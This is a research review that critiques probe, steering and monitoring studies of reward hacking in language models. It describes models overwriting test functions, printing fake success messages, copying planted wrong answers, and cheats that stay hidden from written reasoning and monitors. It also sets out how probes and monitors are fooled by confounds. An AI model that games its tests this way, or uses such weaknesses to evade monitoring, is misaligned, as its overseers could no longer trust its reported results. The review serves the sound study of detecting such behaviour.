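Beigi and colleagues report correlations between the three abilities they track during training, which a reader could easily mistake for cosines between directions. In fact they are correlations between the scores that judges gave to the model's written answers:

| Pair of abilities | Correlation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness and explaining exploits | 0.28 | 0.12 |
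| Assessing correctness and predicting the tests | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Predicting the tests and explaining exploits | 0.58 | 0.39 |

For three scores, the participation ratio is 9 / (3 + 2 × the sum of the squared correlations). It is 1 if the scores always rise and fall together and 3 if they are unrelated. Here it is about 2.1 before adjustment and 2.6 after adjusting for how far training had progressed, whether the solution was a hack, its test scores, its length and the type of exploit. The judges gave 40% of examples high scores on both correctness and predicting the tests, but only 23% received high scores on all three abilities.

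The scores are therefore related but separable. Some of this separation may come from measurement, because the model answered a different question for each ability and judges make errors. Both tend to lower the correlations. More importantly, the model's answers could be separable even if its activations represent the three abilities along overlapping directions.

The paper does check the activations themselves, by testing whether examples that score high for correctness and low for predicting the tests project more strongly onto the correctness vector than onto the test-prediction vector. It concludes that the three signals are distinct. But the signals are clearest at different layers, so a comparison of the three vectors would also have to separate differences in meaning from differences between layers.

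Beigi and colleagues also removed the directions for all three abilities at once, which reduced cheating. Because they chose a layer for each ability separately, this isn't the same as removing a three-dimensional subspace from one layer. To count dimensions, they could instead remove the directions one after another at a single layer. They could also test more directly whether cheating has a common direction by computing one vector for each of their three known exploits and comparing their spread with the spread of vectors computed from shuffled labels.

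### Directions in the models that award the scores

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HARVE* that reward hacking is multidimensional, but they study reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during that model's training, and it can give bad answers high scores. Its activations show what makes a bad answer score well, which may have little to do with what happens inside a model when it cheats.

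The team assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one bad, covering 13 ways of fooling a reward model, including invented authority, flattery and the removal of necessary caveats. Reward models were much more vulnerable to some of these than to others. One three-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs where the bad one lacked its caveats, but it did so in every pair that tested one type of broken reasoning.

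A reward model of this kind computes its score as *w*·*h*, where *h* is the final activation and *w* is a fixed vector. Liu and colleagues found a direction for each of the three or four kinds of bad answer that a reward model handled worst. Each direction was the average difference between the bad and good answers' activations, using only pairs where the model preferred the bad one. They then subtracted from *w* its projection onto the subspace spanned by these directions, usually multiplied by a factor somewhat above 1. Across eight reward models, this raised the preference for good answers on the targeted kinds by an average of 21 percentage points.

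The method is useful, but the number of dimensions follows from the number of kinds the team selected. They discard a dimension only if the directions are almost exactly redundant, so three noisy estimates of one direction would still count as three dimensions. A better test of whether several dimensions are needed would compare the full subspace with a single direction averaged over all the kinds.

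The team's other argument for multiple dimensions comes from splitting each direction into a part that reflects polished, elaborate style and a remainder. Removing the style part alone lowered the preference for good answers by 0.8 points on average, and removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.3. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7, which is more than the two separate effects combined, so the team infers that the parts interact.

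But parts that don't interact can produce the same pattern. Suppose style adds 1 to a bad answer's lead in reward score over the good one, the remainder adds 1, and everything else subtracts 0.5, so the bad answer leads by 1.5. Removing either part alone leaves it ahead by 0.5, and removing both leaves it behind by 0.5. The pattern appears even though the contributions just add up, because the measure only records which answer scores higher. The result does suggest that style is not the whole explanation, since removing it alone did not help on average.

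### A reported collapse

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, appears to offer much stronger evidence. It reports that gaming behaviours undergo a "severe dimensional collapse" at layer 6 of a 36-layer Qwen3 model. The paper compares an aligned version of the model with one trained to write at length and another trained to flatter the user. An estimate of dimension based on the distances between neighbouring activations was about 25 in the first layers, fell to about 9 at layer 6, and returned to about 25 at layer 7.

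The details do not support a connection with gaming, because the aligned version collapsed about as much, to 9.6 dimensions compared with 9.2 for each of the other two. The training also seems to have had little effect on behaviour. The three versions had average flattery scores of 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407, and the version trained to write at length produced answers only about 1% longer than the aligned one. The paper interprets this as gaming that behavioural tests do not detect, but a simpler explanation is that the models barely learned to game anything.

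The direction that the paper identifies with flattery accounts for 87% of the variation in the layer's output. When the researchers removed it, all three versions of the model, including the aligned one, produced loops of punctuation, so the model probably needs this direction to write any text at all. The dimension count also depends heavily on the method. If one direction accounts for 87% of the variation, the participation ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.87², or about 1.3, but the estimate based on neighbours was about 9 for the same layer.

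The submission also reports that the flattery and length directions are almost perpendicular at layer 6 (85°), and infers that the two behaviours use separate mechanisms. But at the last layer the angle is only 17°. Because the models behave so similarly, neither angle is good evidence about how gaming works.

### Three different things called low-rank

Papers on this subject often call a result "low-rank", meaning that a few directions account for most of it. They use the term for three different objects, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

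The subspace of a behaviour consists of the directions along which cheating and honest activations differ within one model. Researchers tried to count these directions in all the work discussed above except the study of reward models. The low-rank shift caused by training is a difference between two models, the one before training and the one after. Researchers measure it by passing the same text through both and comparing their activations.

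The direction in which training shifts activations can be completely unrelated to the direction that separates cheating from honest activations. Suppose that training adds (5, 0) to every activation, and that cheating activations differ from honest ones by (0, 1), both before and after training. The shift is one-dimensional and large, but a probe along it would be useless for detecting cheating.

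The experimenter who trained a half-billion-parameter model on long sums measured such a shift in a separate training run with no loophole. In the early and middle layers, one direction accounted for about 40 to 50% of the change in activations on correct solutions, and five accounted for 60 to 77%. Random weight changes of the same size as those from training moved the later layers' activations about a hundred times less, so the shift did not come just from disturbing the network. But this model was learning to do arithmetic honestly, so a low-rank shift is not evidence that a model has learned to cheat.

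A low-rank weight update is a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in its activations. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) subtract each weight matrix before training from the same matrix at a later step. They split the difference into a sum of terms σ*uv*ᵀ, ordered by size. When an activation *h* enters the matrix, each term adds *u* to the output, scaled by σ and by the projection of *h* onto *v*. If one term dominates, training has mostly changed that matrix's output along one direction.

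Even when the change to each matrix is simple, the model's activations can change along more than one direction. A language model has many weight matrices, each with its own *u*, and later layers transform what the earlier ones add.

Deng and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and compared it with a model trained without hacking. In the run without hacking, the main direction *u* at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 with the one at step 80, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in the least similar layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. The five largest directions showed the same pattern.

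The team interprets this as training drifting away from a stable path. A less specific explanation is that the model learned two things, one after the other. Under ordinary training it was exploiting the loophole almost fully by about step 50, so comparing steps 20 and 80 covers the period when its behaviour changed most. A model that switched from one honest method to another might show a similar turn.

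They also tried to prevent cheating by restricting training to a few directions taken from brief training on clean data. With one direction, the model did not fully exploit the loophole within 400 steps, and with five or ten it was still not hacking at 200 steps. After two passes through the data, it scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on problems without the loophole, compared with zero for ordinary training. This is a large practical benefit, but any tight restriction on training might slow the discovery of a loophole. The paper compares its method with two other ways of stabilising training, but restricting training to the same number of random directions would better test whether the clean directions themselves matter.

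## Ruling out other explanations for a probe's success

A probe with a high AUROC can separate cheating examples from honest ones, but it may do so using a difference unrelated to cheating, such as the problem the model was working on, the length of its answer or the format of its prompt. It makes sense to start with the controls that catch faults in the experiment itself, because if those fail, the results of the later controls mean little.

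### Splitting the data and shuffling the labels

All the rollouts on one problem should go into either the training data or the test data. Suppose a model cheats in 90 of 100 rollouts on problem A and 10 of 100 on problem B. A probe that detects only which problem a rollout comes from, and scores every rollout on A higher, has an AUROC of 0.90. If both problems appear in both sets, the test won't reveal that the probe is detecting the problem rather than the cheating. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by assigning each problem to only one of the training, validation and test sets.

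If the model cheats mostly on hard problems, a probe that detects difficulty will predict cheating even when the training and test sets share no problems. Comparing cheating and honest rollouts only within the same problem, as Jiang and colleagues did, rules out this explanation too.

Next, researchers repeat the whole analysis with the labels "cheating" and "honest" assigned at random. If the new probe still beats chance on the test data, the experiment has a flaw, such as test examples leaking into the training data or researchers choosing the layer by its test score. This control can't rule out that the original probe detects only answer length or prompt format, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with those features as well as with cheating.

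The chance level also depends on which measure a study reports. Some studies of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, report the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, whether above or below. Because this is the largest of many distances, it is well above zero even for meaningless directions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), Noël took the prompt pairs behind one set of published results, randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as positive, and recomputed the directions. Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions reached 70 to 116% of the published distances. For the largest model, the published distance was 0.190, while meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

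Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding use of random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which tested probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that gets 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its high accuracy could come largely from memorising. The equivalent for cheating would be to give all rollouts of a problem the same random label, then test the probe on further rollouts of the same problems. A high score would show that the probe can recognise individual problems.

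*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A probe that relies on answer length could be just as selective as one that detects the intended property, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* is too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode that property.

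### Random and placebo directions

If cheating and honest rollouts differ in enough ways, almost any direction will partly separate them. Scoring random directions tests for this. A placebo direction is a harder test because researchers build it the same way as the real one, but from an unrelated contrast. Wu and Tang built placebo directions from verbosity, formality and code style, and all of them scored close to chance. Beigi and colleagues used success at coding, and the resulting directions were weaker than the ones they were studying.

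A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, shows what a placebo can reveal. It tested gradient routing, a method for confining unwanted habits to a removable part of a model. The tasks were LeetCode problems in which the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Training changed only two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. The experimenter used a direction to score each rollout, and what the model learned from rollouts that looked like cheating went into one of the adapters, called the quarantine adapter. The experimenter removed this adapter before testing the model.

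At first, the method seemed to work perfectly, but so did a direction for vampires versus werewolves:

| Direction used for routing | Cheating rate in the final model |
|---|---|
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

A shortcut in the experiment explained the result. The model took more than 40 hours to discover the loophole by itself, so the experimenter inserted four ready-made cheats into each batch of about 32 rollouts for the first 30 steps, which cut the time to five hours. The experimenter didn't insert any ready-made honest solutions, so the direction only had to distinguish outside text from the model's own writing, and apparently any meaningful contrast was enough for that.

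The result for the random direction is harder to interpret. Each test used 32 prompts, so 9.4% is about three instances of cheating. Unlike the other two directions, the random one also lay outside the subspace in which the adapters worked, so its lack of meaning was not the only difference.

The experimenter then removed the confound by using only rollouts that the model had written itself, and measured how well several directions classified them. The measure was an F-beta score, which combines precision, the share of flagged rollouts that are cheats, with recall, the share of cheats that the classifier flags:

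F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. The experimenter chose β = 0.5 to give precision more weight. A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 then scores 0.67, while one with the two values swapped scores 0.44. Both have an F1 of 0.53. Earlier work had found that gradient routing still works when 40 to 50% of the labels for unwanted examples are missing, so low recall is tolerable. A false alarm sends what the model learns from an honest example into the adapter that will be removed. The experimenter inferred that false alarms would be more harmful than missed examples, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this.

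| Where the direction was computed | Fitted on true labels | Vampires versus werewolves | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Adapter output | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

In the residual stream, the directions computed without labelled rollouts scored 0.33 to 0.37, not far above the placebo's 0.26. In the weight gradients, which describe how each rollout would change the model, the placebo scored higher than the hand-written pairs. The experimenter had also tried several kinds of pairs and kept the best-performing ones, so the scores for the real contrasts are probably slightly too high.

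The F-beta score from guessing depends on how common cheats are. A classifier that flags every rollout has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of cheats, so it would score 0.26 if about 22% of the rollouts were cheats. These scores also don't directly contradict the AUROC of 0.97 that Wu and Tang reported for a similar loophole, because when cheats are rare, a classifier can rank rollouts well and still raise mostly false alarms.

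The direction fitted on true labels scored 0.69, which shows that the residual stream contained more linearly readable information about which rollouts cheated than the other directions captured. The poor scores of those other directions are therefore evidence that contrasting a few pairs of examples didn't find a cheating direction, and don't rule out that one exists in this model.

### Surface features and wording

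Researchers can also measure how well simple features of the text, such as length, separate the classes without any activations. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, is a stronger check than length. On the 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness use for testing, Noël found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.595, but a bag-of-words classifier reached 0.993. The evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choice" and "would", while the others were real requests, with words such as "write" and "message". A direction that represents the multiple-choice format would therefore do well on this test.

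The harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues used to study refusal are just as easy to separate by their words (AUROC 0.993), and length alone gives 0.799. The words are less clearly a confound here, though, because a request is often harmful because of what its words mean. Their main evidence also came from removing the direction rather than from classifying requests. If a bag-of-words classifier succeeds, the probe needs a better test, but it hasn't necessarily failed.

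The better test breaks the link between the label and the surface feature. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* by having a language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The original requests were shorter than the benchmark questions (a median of 113 characters against 248), so Devbunova first selected requests to match the distribution of lengths. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary requests. The training data for another probe also included the rewritten requests and conversational prompts that stood in for evaluations without the benchmark format.

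| Prompts | Flagged as evaluation, usual training | Flagged as evaluation, varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts standing in for evaluations | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. Whether the other probe learned to recognise evaluations is less certain, because all the conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a single dataset of dialogues, and the probe might have learned to recognise that dataset instead.

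Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes from earlier work, using false answers that models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, most probes separated these false answers from the default assistant's true answers with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the instruction. When the team placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

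In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. Scores this low suggest that the probes were detecting obedience instead of truth, since a probe that had only lost the signal would score near 0.5. The exception scored 0.96 here, but it had ranked answers almost entirely the wrong way round in a different test.

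The team then trained a probe on facts together with questions where the instructions required a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 with the shared instruction and 1.00 on the three tests for specific confounds. The perfect scores are expected, because the team designed the training data to remove those confounds. In another model, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.17 with the shared instruction, so there are probably other, unidentified confounds.

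A similar test for cheating could include both honest rollouts in which the user asks the model to correct a faulty test and cheating rollouts in which the model memorises the expected answers without editing the test file. A probe that only detects edits to test files would give the honest rollouts higher cheating scores than the cheating ones.

The wording of the examples used to build a direction can matter as much as the concept they are meant to convey. Noël compared directions for evaluation awareness built from different wordings around identical tasks. Directions built with the same wording from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions built with different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in deception probes' performance.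 Comparing a cheating direction with a placebo is therefore a weak test unless each is built from several wordings rather than one pair of prompts.

### When the output already gives the cheat away

The arithmetic experiment shows how a probe can pass several controls and still have no practical use. In it, a half-billion-parameter model learned to copy a wrong answer from its prompt. The grader accepted both the correct answer and the total obtained by ignoring the minus signs, so for 25 − 12 − 18 it accepted both −5 and 55. The model never found this loophole by itself, so the experimenter put the wrong total in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", added an example that copied it, and lengthened the sums to eight numbers. Within about five training steps, the model was copying that number every time.

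The experimenter trained a logistic regression probe on the tokens the model wrote, kept the prompts for training and testing separate, and compared it with simpler detectors:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on all the tokens the model wrote | 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few of those tokens | 0.996 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Probability that the model gave its own output | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.54 |

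A detector that checked whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time, so the probe added nothing beyond what a reader could learn from the prompt and the answer. The probe also succeeded on the first few tokens, but this was not an early warning, because a cheat was only a few tokens long and those tokens already contained the answer.

The probe is unnecessary because the prompt matches it, and the result for answer size suggests that it might be detecting large numbers. Ignoring minus signs makes totals larger, so a probe for large numbers would do almost as well. Comparing cheats with honest answers of about the same size could test whether the probe relies on size. The two groups would still differ in other ways, since the cheats were bare numbers and honest attempts normally included working.

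The output baseline tests only whether the probe helps detect cheating. A probe that does no better than the baseline might still have found a direction that the model uses to cheat. For long coding rollouts, a fair baseline would be another language model that reads the reasoning and the code, because a simple text match would miss most cheats.

### Detecting the cheat or the fine-tuning?

Wilhelm and colleagues trained their classifier on a cheating version and an ordinary version of each model, then compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's. The F1 scores for these versions, and for four mixtures that the classifier had not seen, were:

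| Share of cheating examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were cheats. A monitor that flags every answer would have an F1 of 0.90 if GPT-4o labelled 82% of the answers as cheats, which could easily be the case for a version trained mostly on cheating. The perfect scores in the top row are not very informative either, because a version trained only on ordinary instructions should produce few cheats.

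The larger worry is that the classifier might detect which version of the model is running, regardless of what the model writes. All versions answered the same prompts, so differences in the questions can't explain the classifier's success. But fine-tuning can change activations in ways that have little to do with the current text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, some built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. For each, the researchers averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. These differences often revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with instructions for baking a cake.

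A classifier that relied on such a mark would probably score the version trained on cheating high, the ordinary version low and the mixtures in between. Wilhelm and colleagues did find that their classifier's average score rose with the share of cheating examples. But a classifier that detects cheating would produce the same pattern if versions trained on more cheating examples cheat more often.

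Some evidence favours the classifier. In the study of fine-tuning traces, mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Wilhelm and colleagues tested four mixtures containing between 10% and 95% ordinary instructions, and the classifier still mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But without the share of cheats for each mixture, it is hard to tell how strongly this agreement supports the classifier.

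A better test would hold the model's weights constant. Researchers could take the version trained on half cheating examples, sample many answers to each prompt, and have people label them without seeing the classifier's scores. They would then compute the AUROC by comparing cheating answers only with honest answers to the same prompt. A classifier that only recognises which version wrote an answer would score about 0.5, because every answer comes from the same version. A score of 0.9 would show that the classifier detects something about the answers themselves, although researchers would still have to check whether it is detecting length or other surface features.

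Researchers could also pass the same fixed answers through both the ordinary version of the model and the cheating one. The classifier is detecting the fine-tuning if its score depends mainly on which version reads the answer, and something in the text if the score depends mainly on whether the answer cheats. This test would be less informative about cheating in progress, because the models would be reading the answers, not writing them.

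### Where nobody can check the output

One objection to the arithmetic experiment is that it tests probes where they aren't needed, since a grader can always recompute a sum. Probes would be most valuable when the correct answer is unknown and the cheat looks like honest work and does not appear in the written reasoning.

The experimenter tried to create a case closer to this by changing the grader to require at least four lines of working, which it did not check for correctness. The model could have earned the reward by inventing some steps and then copying the printed number, but it never learned to. The cheating rate stayed near zero, and honest accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, and this model apparently never produced a disguised cheat. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a probe would detect one,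 and it was a single run of one very small model.

The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a probe that detects obvious cheats would also detect hidden ones. A probe trained on bare copied numbers might rely on the absence of working, and a disguised cheat would include working.

To test probes on hidden cheats, researchers need information that the monitor lacks. They could label the rollouts with hidden tests, give a monitoring model only the transcript, and measure whether combining the probe's score with the monitor's catches more cheats at the same rate of false alarms. Monitors have room for improvement in realistic settings, since those in ImpossibleBench missed many of the cheats on software repairs. Meek and colleagues made a similar comparison when they added projections to a predictor based on turn number and length, but a model that reads the transcript would be a stronger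 baseline.

The closest existing evidence comes from Beigi and colleagues. When they asked their model directly how a solution might exploit the tests, about a third of what it identified had been missing from its written reasoning. Activation scores were high, between 0.74 and 0.88, on examples where an ability appeared in the direct answers but not in the reasoning, so the probe detected abilities that were missing from the reasoning. But the team built this probe from the model's answers to direct questions, so in these cases a monitor could have asked the model instead. The experiment did not include the more important case of a model that also conceals the cheat when asked.

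### A checklist for judging a cheating probe

- Did the researchers keep all rollouts on one problem on the same side of the split, and does the probe also work within a single problem?
- How high is the score with shuffled labels when the researchers choose the layer in the same way?
- Does the direction beat both random directions and several placebo directions built by the same recipe?
- Do different wordings of the same contrast produce directions that work equally well?
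- How well do length, word counts and prompt format separate the examples by themselves?
- Does the probe give low scores to honest work that looks like cheating, and high scores to cheats that look honest?
- Did the same model, with the same weights, write both the cheating and the honest rollouts?
- If the score is an F1 or F-beta, what would a monitor that flags everything score?
- How many cheats does the probe catch that a monitor with access only to the prompt and the output would miss?

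## Testing the direction on new tasks, domains and checkpoints

A probe can pass every control on one dataset and fail on the next, so researchers also test a direction on data unlike those they used to compute it. From the smallest change to the largest, the main tests are:

| What changes | What success would show |
|---|---|
| The problem | The direction doesn't depend on recognising particular problems |
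| The exploit | It isn't a detector for one trick, such as editing a test file |
| The domain, for example from code to writing | It doesn't depend on features of code |
| The checkpoint, meaning a version of the model saved at another point in training | Researchers can compute the direction once and keep using it as the model changes |
| The behaviour, for example from cheating to lying | It represents something broader than cheating |

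A direction that also detects new behaviours can be too broad for monitoring. A cheating monitor, for example, would be less useful if it also raised an alarm whenever a model wrote about a liar.

### New problems and new exploits

In some studies, the setup guarantees that the test problems are new. Meek and colleagues have one rollout per problem, so every held-out rollout is on a problem not used to compute their direction. Wu and Tang computed theirs from everyday sentences, so every programming problem was new. In both studies, projections onto the direction still helped to identify cheating.

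Beigi and colleagues went a step further and tested new exploits. Their model learned three ways to fool the tests: submitting an object that equals anything, ending the program before a test can fail, and adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The team held out whole families of exploits and compared the AUROCs with those for ordinary held-out examples:

| Ability that the direction tracks | Ordinary held-out examples | Held-out exploits |
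|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Predicting whether flawed tests would accept it | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Each direction kept about 90% of its margin over chance, so none depends much on detecting a particular trick. This is most impressive for the direction for explaining exploits, because an explanation of exiting early has little in common with an explanation of using an object that equals anything.

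However, these directions predict how well the model will answer questions about a finished solution. The result therefore shows that a signal for understanding exploits carries over to other exploits, but a signal for choosing to cheat might not carry over. The team also computed the directions at step 200, when training had already rewarded the model for all three exploits, so the held-out exploits were not new to the model. An exploit that the model had never used would be a harder test.

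The team copied the model at about step 180 and blocked two of the three exploits in each copy, so that only one still earned a reward. Each copy switched to the exploit that still worked, which soon made up 85 to 91% of its cheats. Its answers to questions about that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour changed. This suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of tricks, but the evidence comes from its answers. Applying the unchanged directions to these copies would show whether their activations follow the same pattern.

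### From everyday sentences to code

Wu and Tang tested a much larger change of domain. Their shortcut direction, which came from sentences about support desks and surveys, had an AUROC of 0.97 on coding rollouts, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for the placebo directions. Cheating rollouts scored higher than both correct and incorrect honest ones, so the direction wasn't just detecting failure to solve the problem. During training, the models' average shortcut score rose closely in step with the cheating rate when they had write access to the tests, and stayed flat when they didn't.

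The directions for deception and evaluation awareness did less well. The deception score rose modestly in both models, but the scores of cheating and honest rollouts overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B. Wu and Tang infer that the models represent this kind of cheating mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and less as deliberate deception.

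That conclusion depends on the sentences behind each label. The printed shortcut examples are all about gaming a measure: closing tickets without fixing anything, inserting keywords that an evaluator looks for, and putting people in a good mood before a satisfaction survey. This is almost the definition of reward hacking, so the coding task differs from the sentences mainly in subject matter. The deception examples are about hidden agendas, and the evaluation-awareness examples are about performing for an observer. The model needs neither to cheat in this experiment, where it replaces the test function with one that prints a success message. If a model had to hide its changes from a reviewer, the deception direction might do better.

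"Shortcut" may also be too broad a name for the direction. A programmer who uses a library function instead of writing a sorting routine takes a legitimate shortcut. If such solutions scored high on the direction, it would represent saving effort, but if they scored low, "gaming a measure" would be a better description.

It is also unclear which token produced the score of 0.97. Wu and Tang don't name one, but their training method takes the score at the prompt's last token, where all of a model's answers to the same prompt have the same score. That score could still give a high AUROC if the comparison pools rollouts from different stages of training. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of rollouts at step 20 and 95% at step 100, and every prompt scores 1 at step 20 and 2 at step 100. Pooling equal numbers of rollouts from the two steps gives an AUROC of 0.95, even though the score can't distinguish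 cheats from other answers within either step.

Scores stayed flat without write access, which rules out a drift that any training would cause, but they could still drift as a model learns to cheat. Researchers could test this by computing the AUROC among the 16 answers to each prompt at a single training step. If it stayed near 0.97, the direction would be detecting something about the answers themselves. If it fell to 0.5, the direction might still help detect that a model has started to cheat, but not which answers cheat.

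### From code to everyday prompts

Meek and colleagues tested the opposite change, from long programming tasks to short everyday requests. They took 400 prompts from School of Reward Hacks, used 91 to choose the strength of each intervention, and tested on the other 309. Another language model judged whether each answer involved cheating and whether it was broken, for example incoherent.

| Intervention | Cheating | Broken answers |
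|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Difference-in-means direction from coding, strength −24 | 28% | 1% |
| Optimised vector from coding, strength 20 | 23% | 11% |
| Optimised vector with new target sentences, strength 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Optimised vector with new target sentences, strength 28 | 6% | 11% |

The difference-in-means direction was the same one used for the coding rollouts, and its effect is too large to be chance. The 90% confidence intervals for the cheating rate are 38 to 47% without steering and 24 to 32% with it. Steering also produced fewer broken answers, so it didn't reduce cheating simply by making the model incoherent.

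The fall to 6% is weaker evidence for a shared direction, because the team refitted that vector for the new task, using target sentences that only refuse to cheat. The cheating sentences that the vector made less likely still came from the coding rollouts, so the team needed no examples of cheating from the new domain. Increasing the vector's strength cut cheating from 12% to 6%, but it also nearly doubled the share of broken answers.

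The team had to choose new strengths and thresholds because activations on everyday prompts lie in a different range along the same direction. Suppose that honest and cheating activations have these projections:

| Domain | Honest | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −6 | 2 |
| Everyday prompts | 10 | 18 |

The direction separates the classes equally well in both domains. But a cap at −2, which changes only the cheating activations on code, would change every activation on everyday prompts and lower the honest ones by 12. A cap at 14 would change only the cheating activations on everyday prompts. A monitor with its alarm threshold at −2 would likewise flag every everyday prompt. The AUROC would not show these problems because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

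Two domains can therefore share a cheating direction but differ in what counts as a normal projection onto it. Using the direction in a new setting requires at least some examples from that setting to determine what is normal there.

The unchanged direction needed a strength of −24, whereas strengths of −2 to −8 had nearly eliminated cheating on code. A different zero point doesn't fully explain this gap, because adding a vector involves no threshold. The later layers might respond to the absolute size of the projection, in which case activations that start higher need a bigger push. Or the coding direction might only partly overlap with the direction that matters for everyday prompts. If the cosine between them were 0.25, a push of 24 along the coding direction would move activations by only 6 along the everyday one, which is within the range that worked for code. To tell these explanations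 apart, researchers could compute a new difference in means from cheating and honest answers to everyday prompts, compare it with the coding direction, and measure how much cheating falls for each unit of push.

A push this large also needs a control comparison. Many answers in School of Reward Hacks cheat by padding or repeating keywords, so anything that made the model write more plainly might reduce the cheating rate. Pushing equally hard along a verbosity direction would test this.

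The experiment tests steering and doesn't measure whether the coding direction can detect cheating on everyday prompts. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which tested probes on models told to deceive and models that deceived unprompted, reports the same for detecting and controlling deception.

### Later checkpoints

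Wu and Tang tested whether training moves their directions by recomputing them in three versions of each model: the original, one trained without write access to the tests, and one trained with it. For all three concepts, the cosine with the original direction was at least 0.99, an angle of at most about 8°. A direction computed before training should therefore still represent the same contrast afterwards, at least over a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step.

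This result is only limited evidence that the directions are stable. The team computed them from the same everyday sentences each time, so errors due to the choice of sentences were largely the same in every version and would hardly lower the cosine. The result also covers only how the models process those sentences. During training, the models went from rewriting tests that their own solutions failed to printing success messages. A direction could still work for sentences about support desks while activations from new kinds of cheating aligned with it less. Reporting the AUROC separately for early and late cheats would test this.

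Heavier training can change how concepts relate to each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models built from them. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on several kinds of true and false statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, probes trained in the same way scored only 0.62 and 0.59. A cheating direction computed in a base model may not work as well in the chat model built from it.

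Wilhelm and colleagues also tested new checkpoints, trained on mixtures of cheating and ordinary data, but their classifier may have partly detected the fine-tuning rather than cheating.

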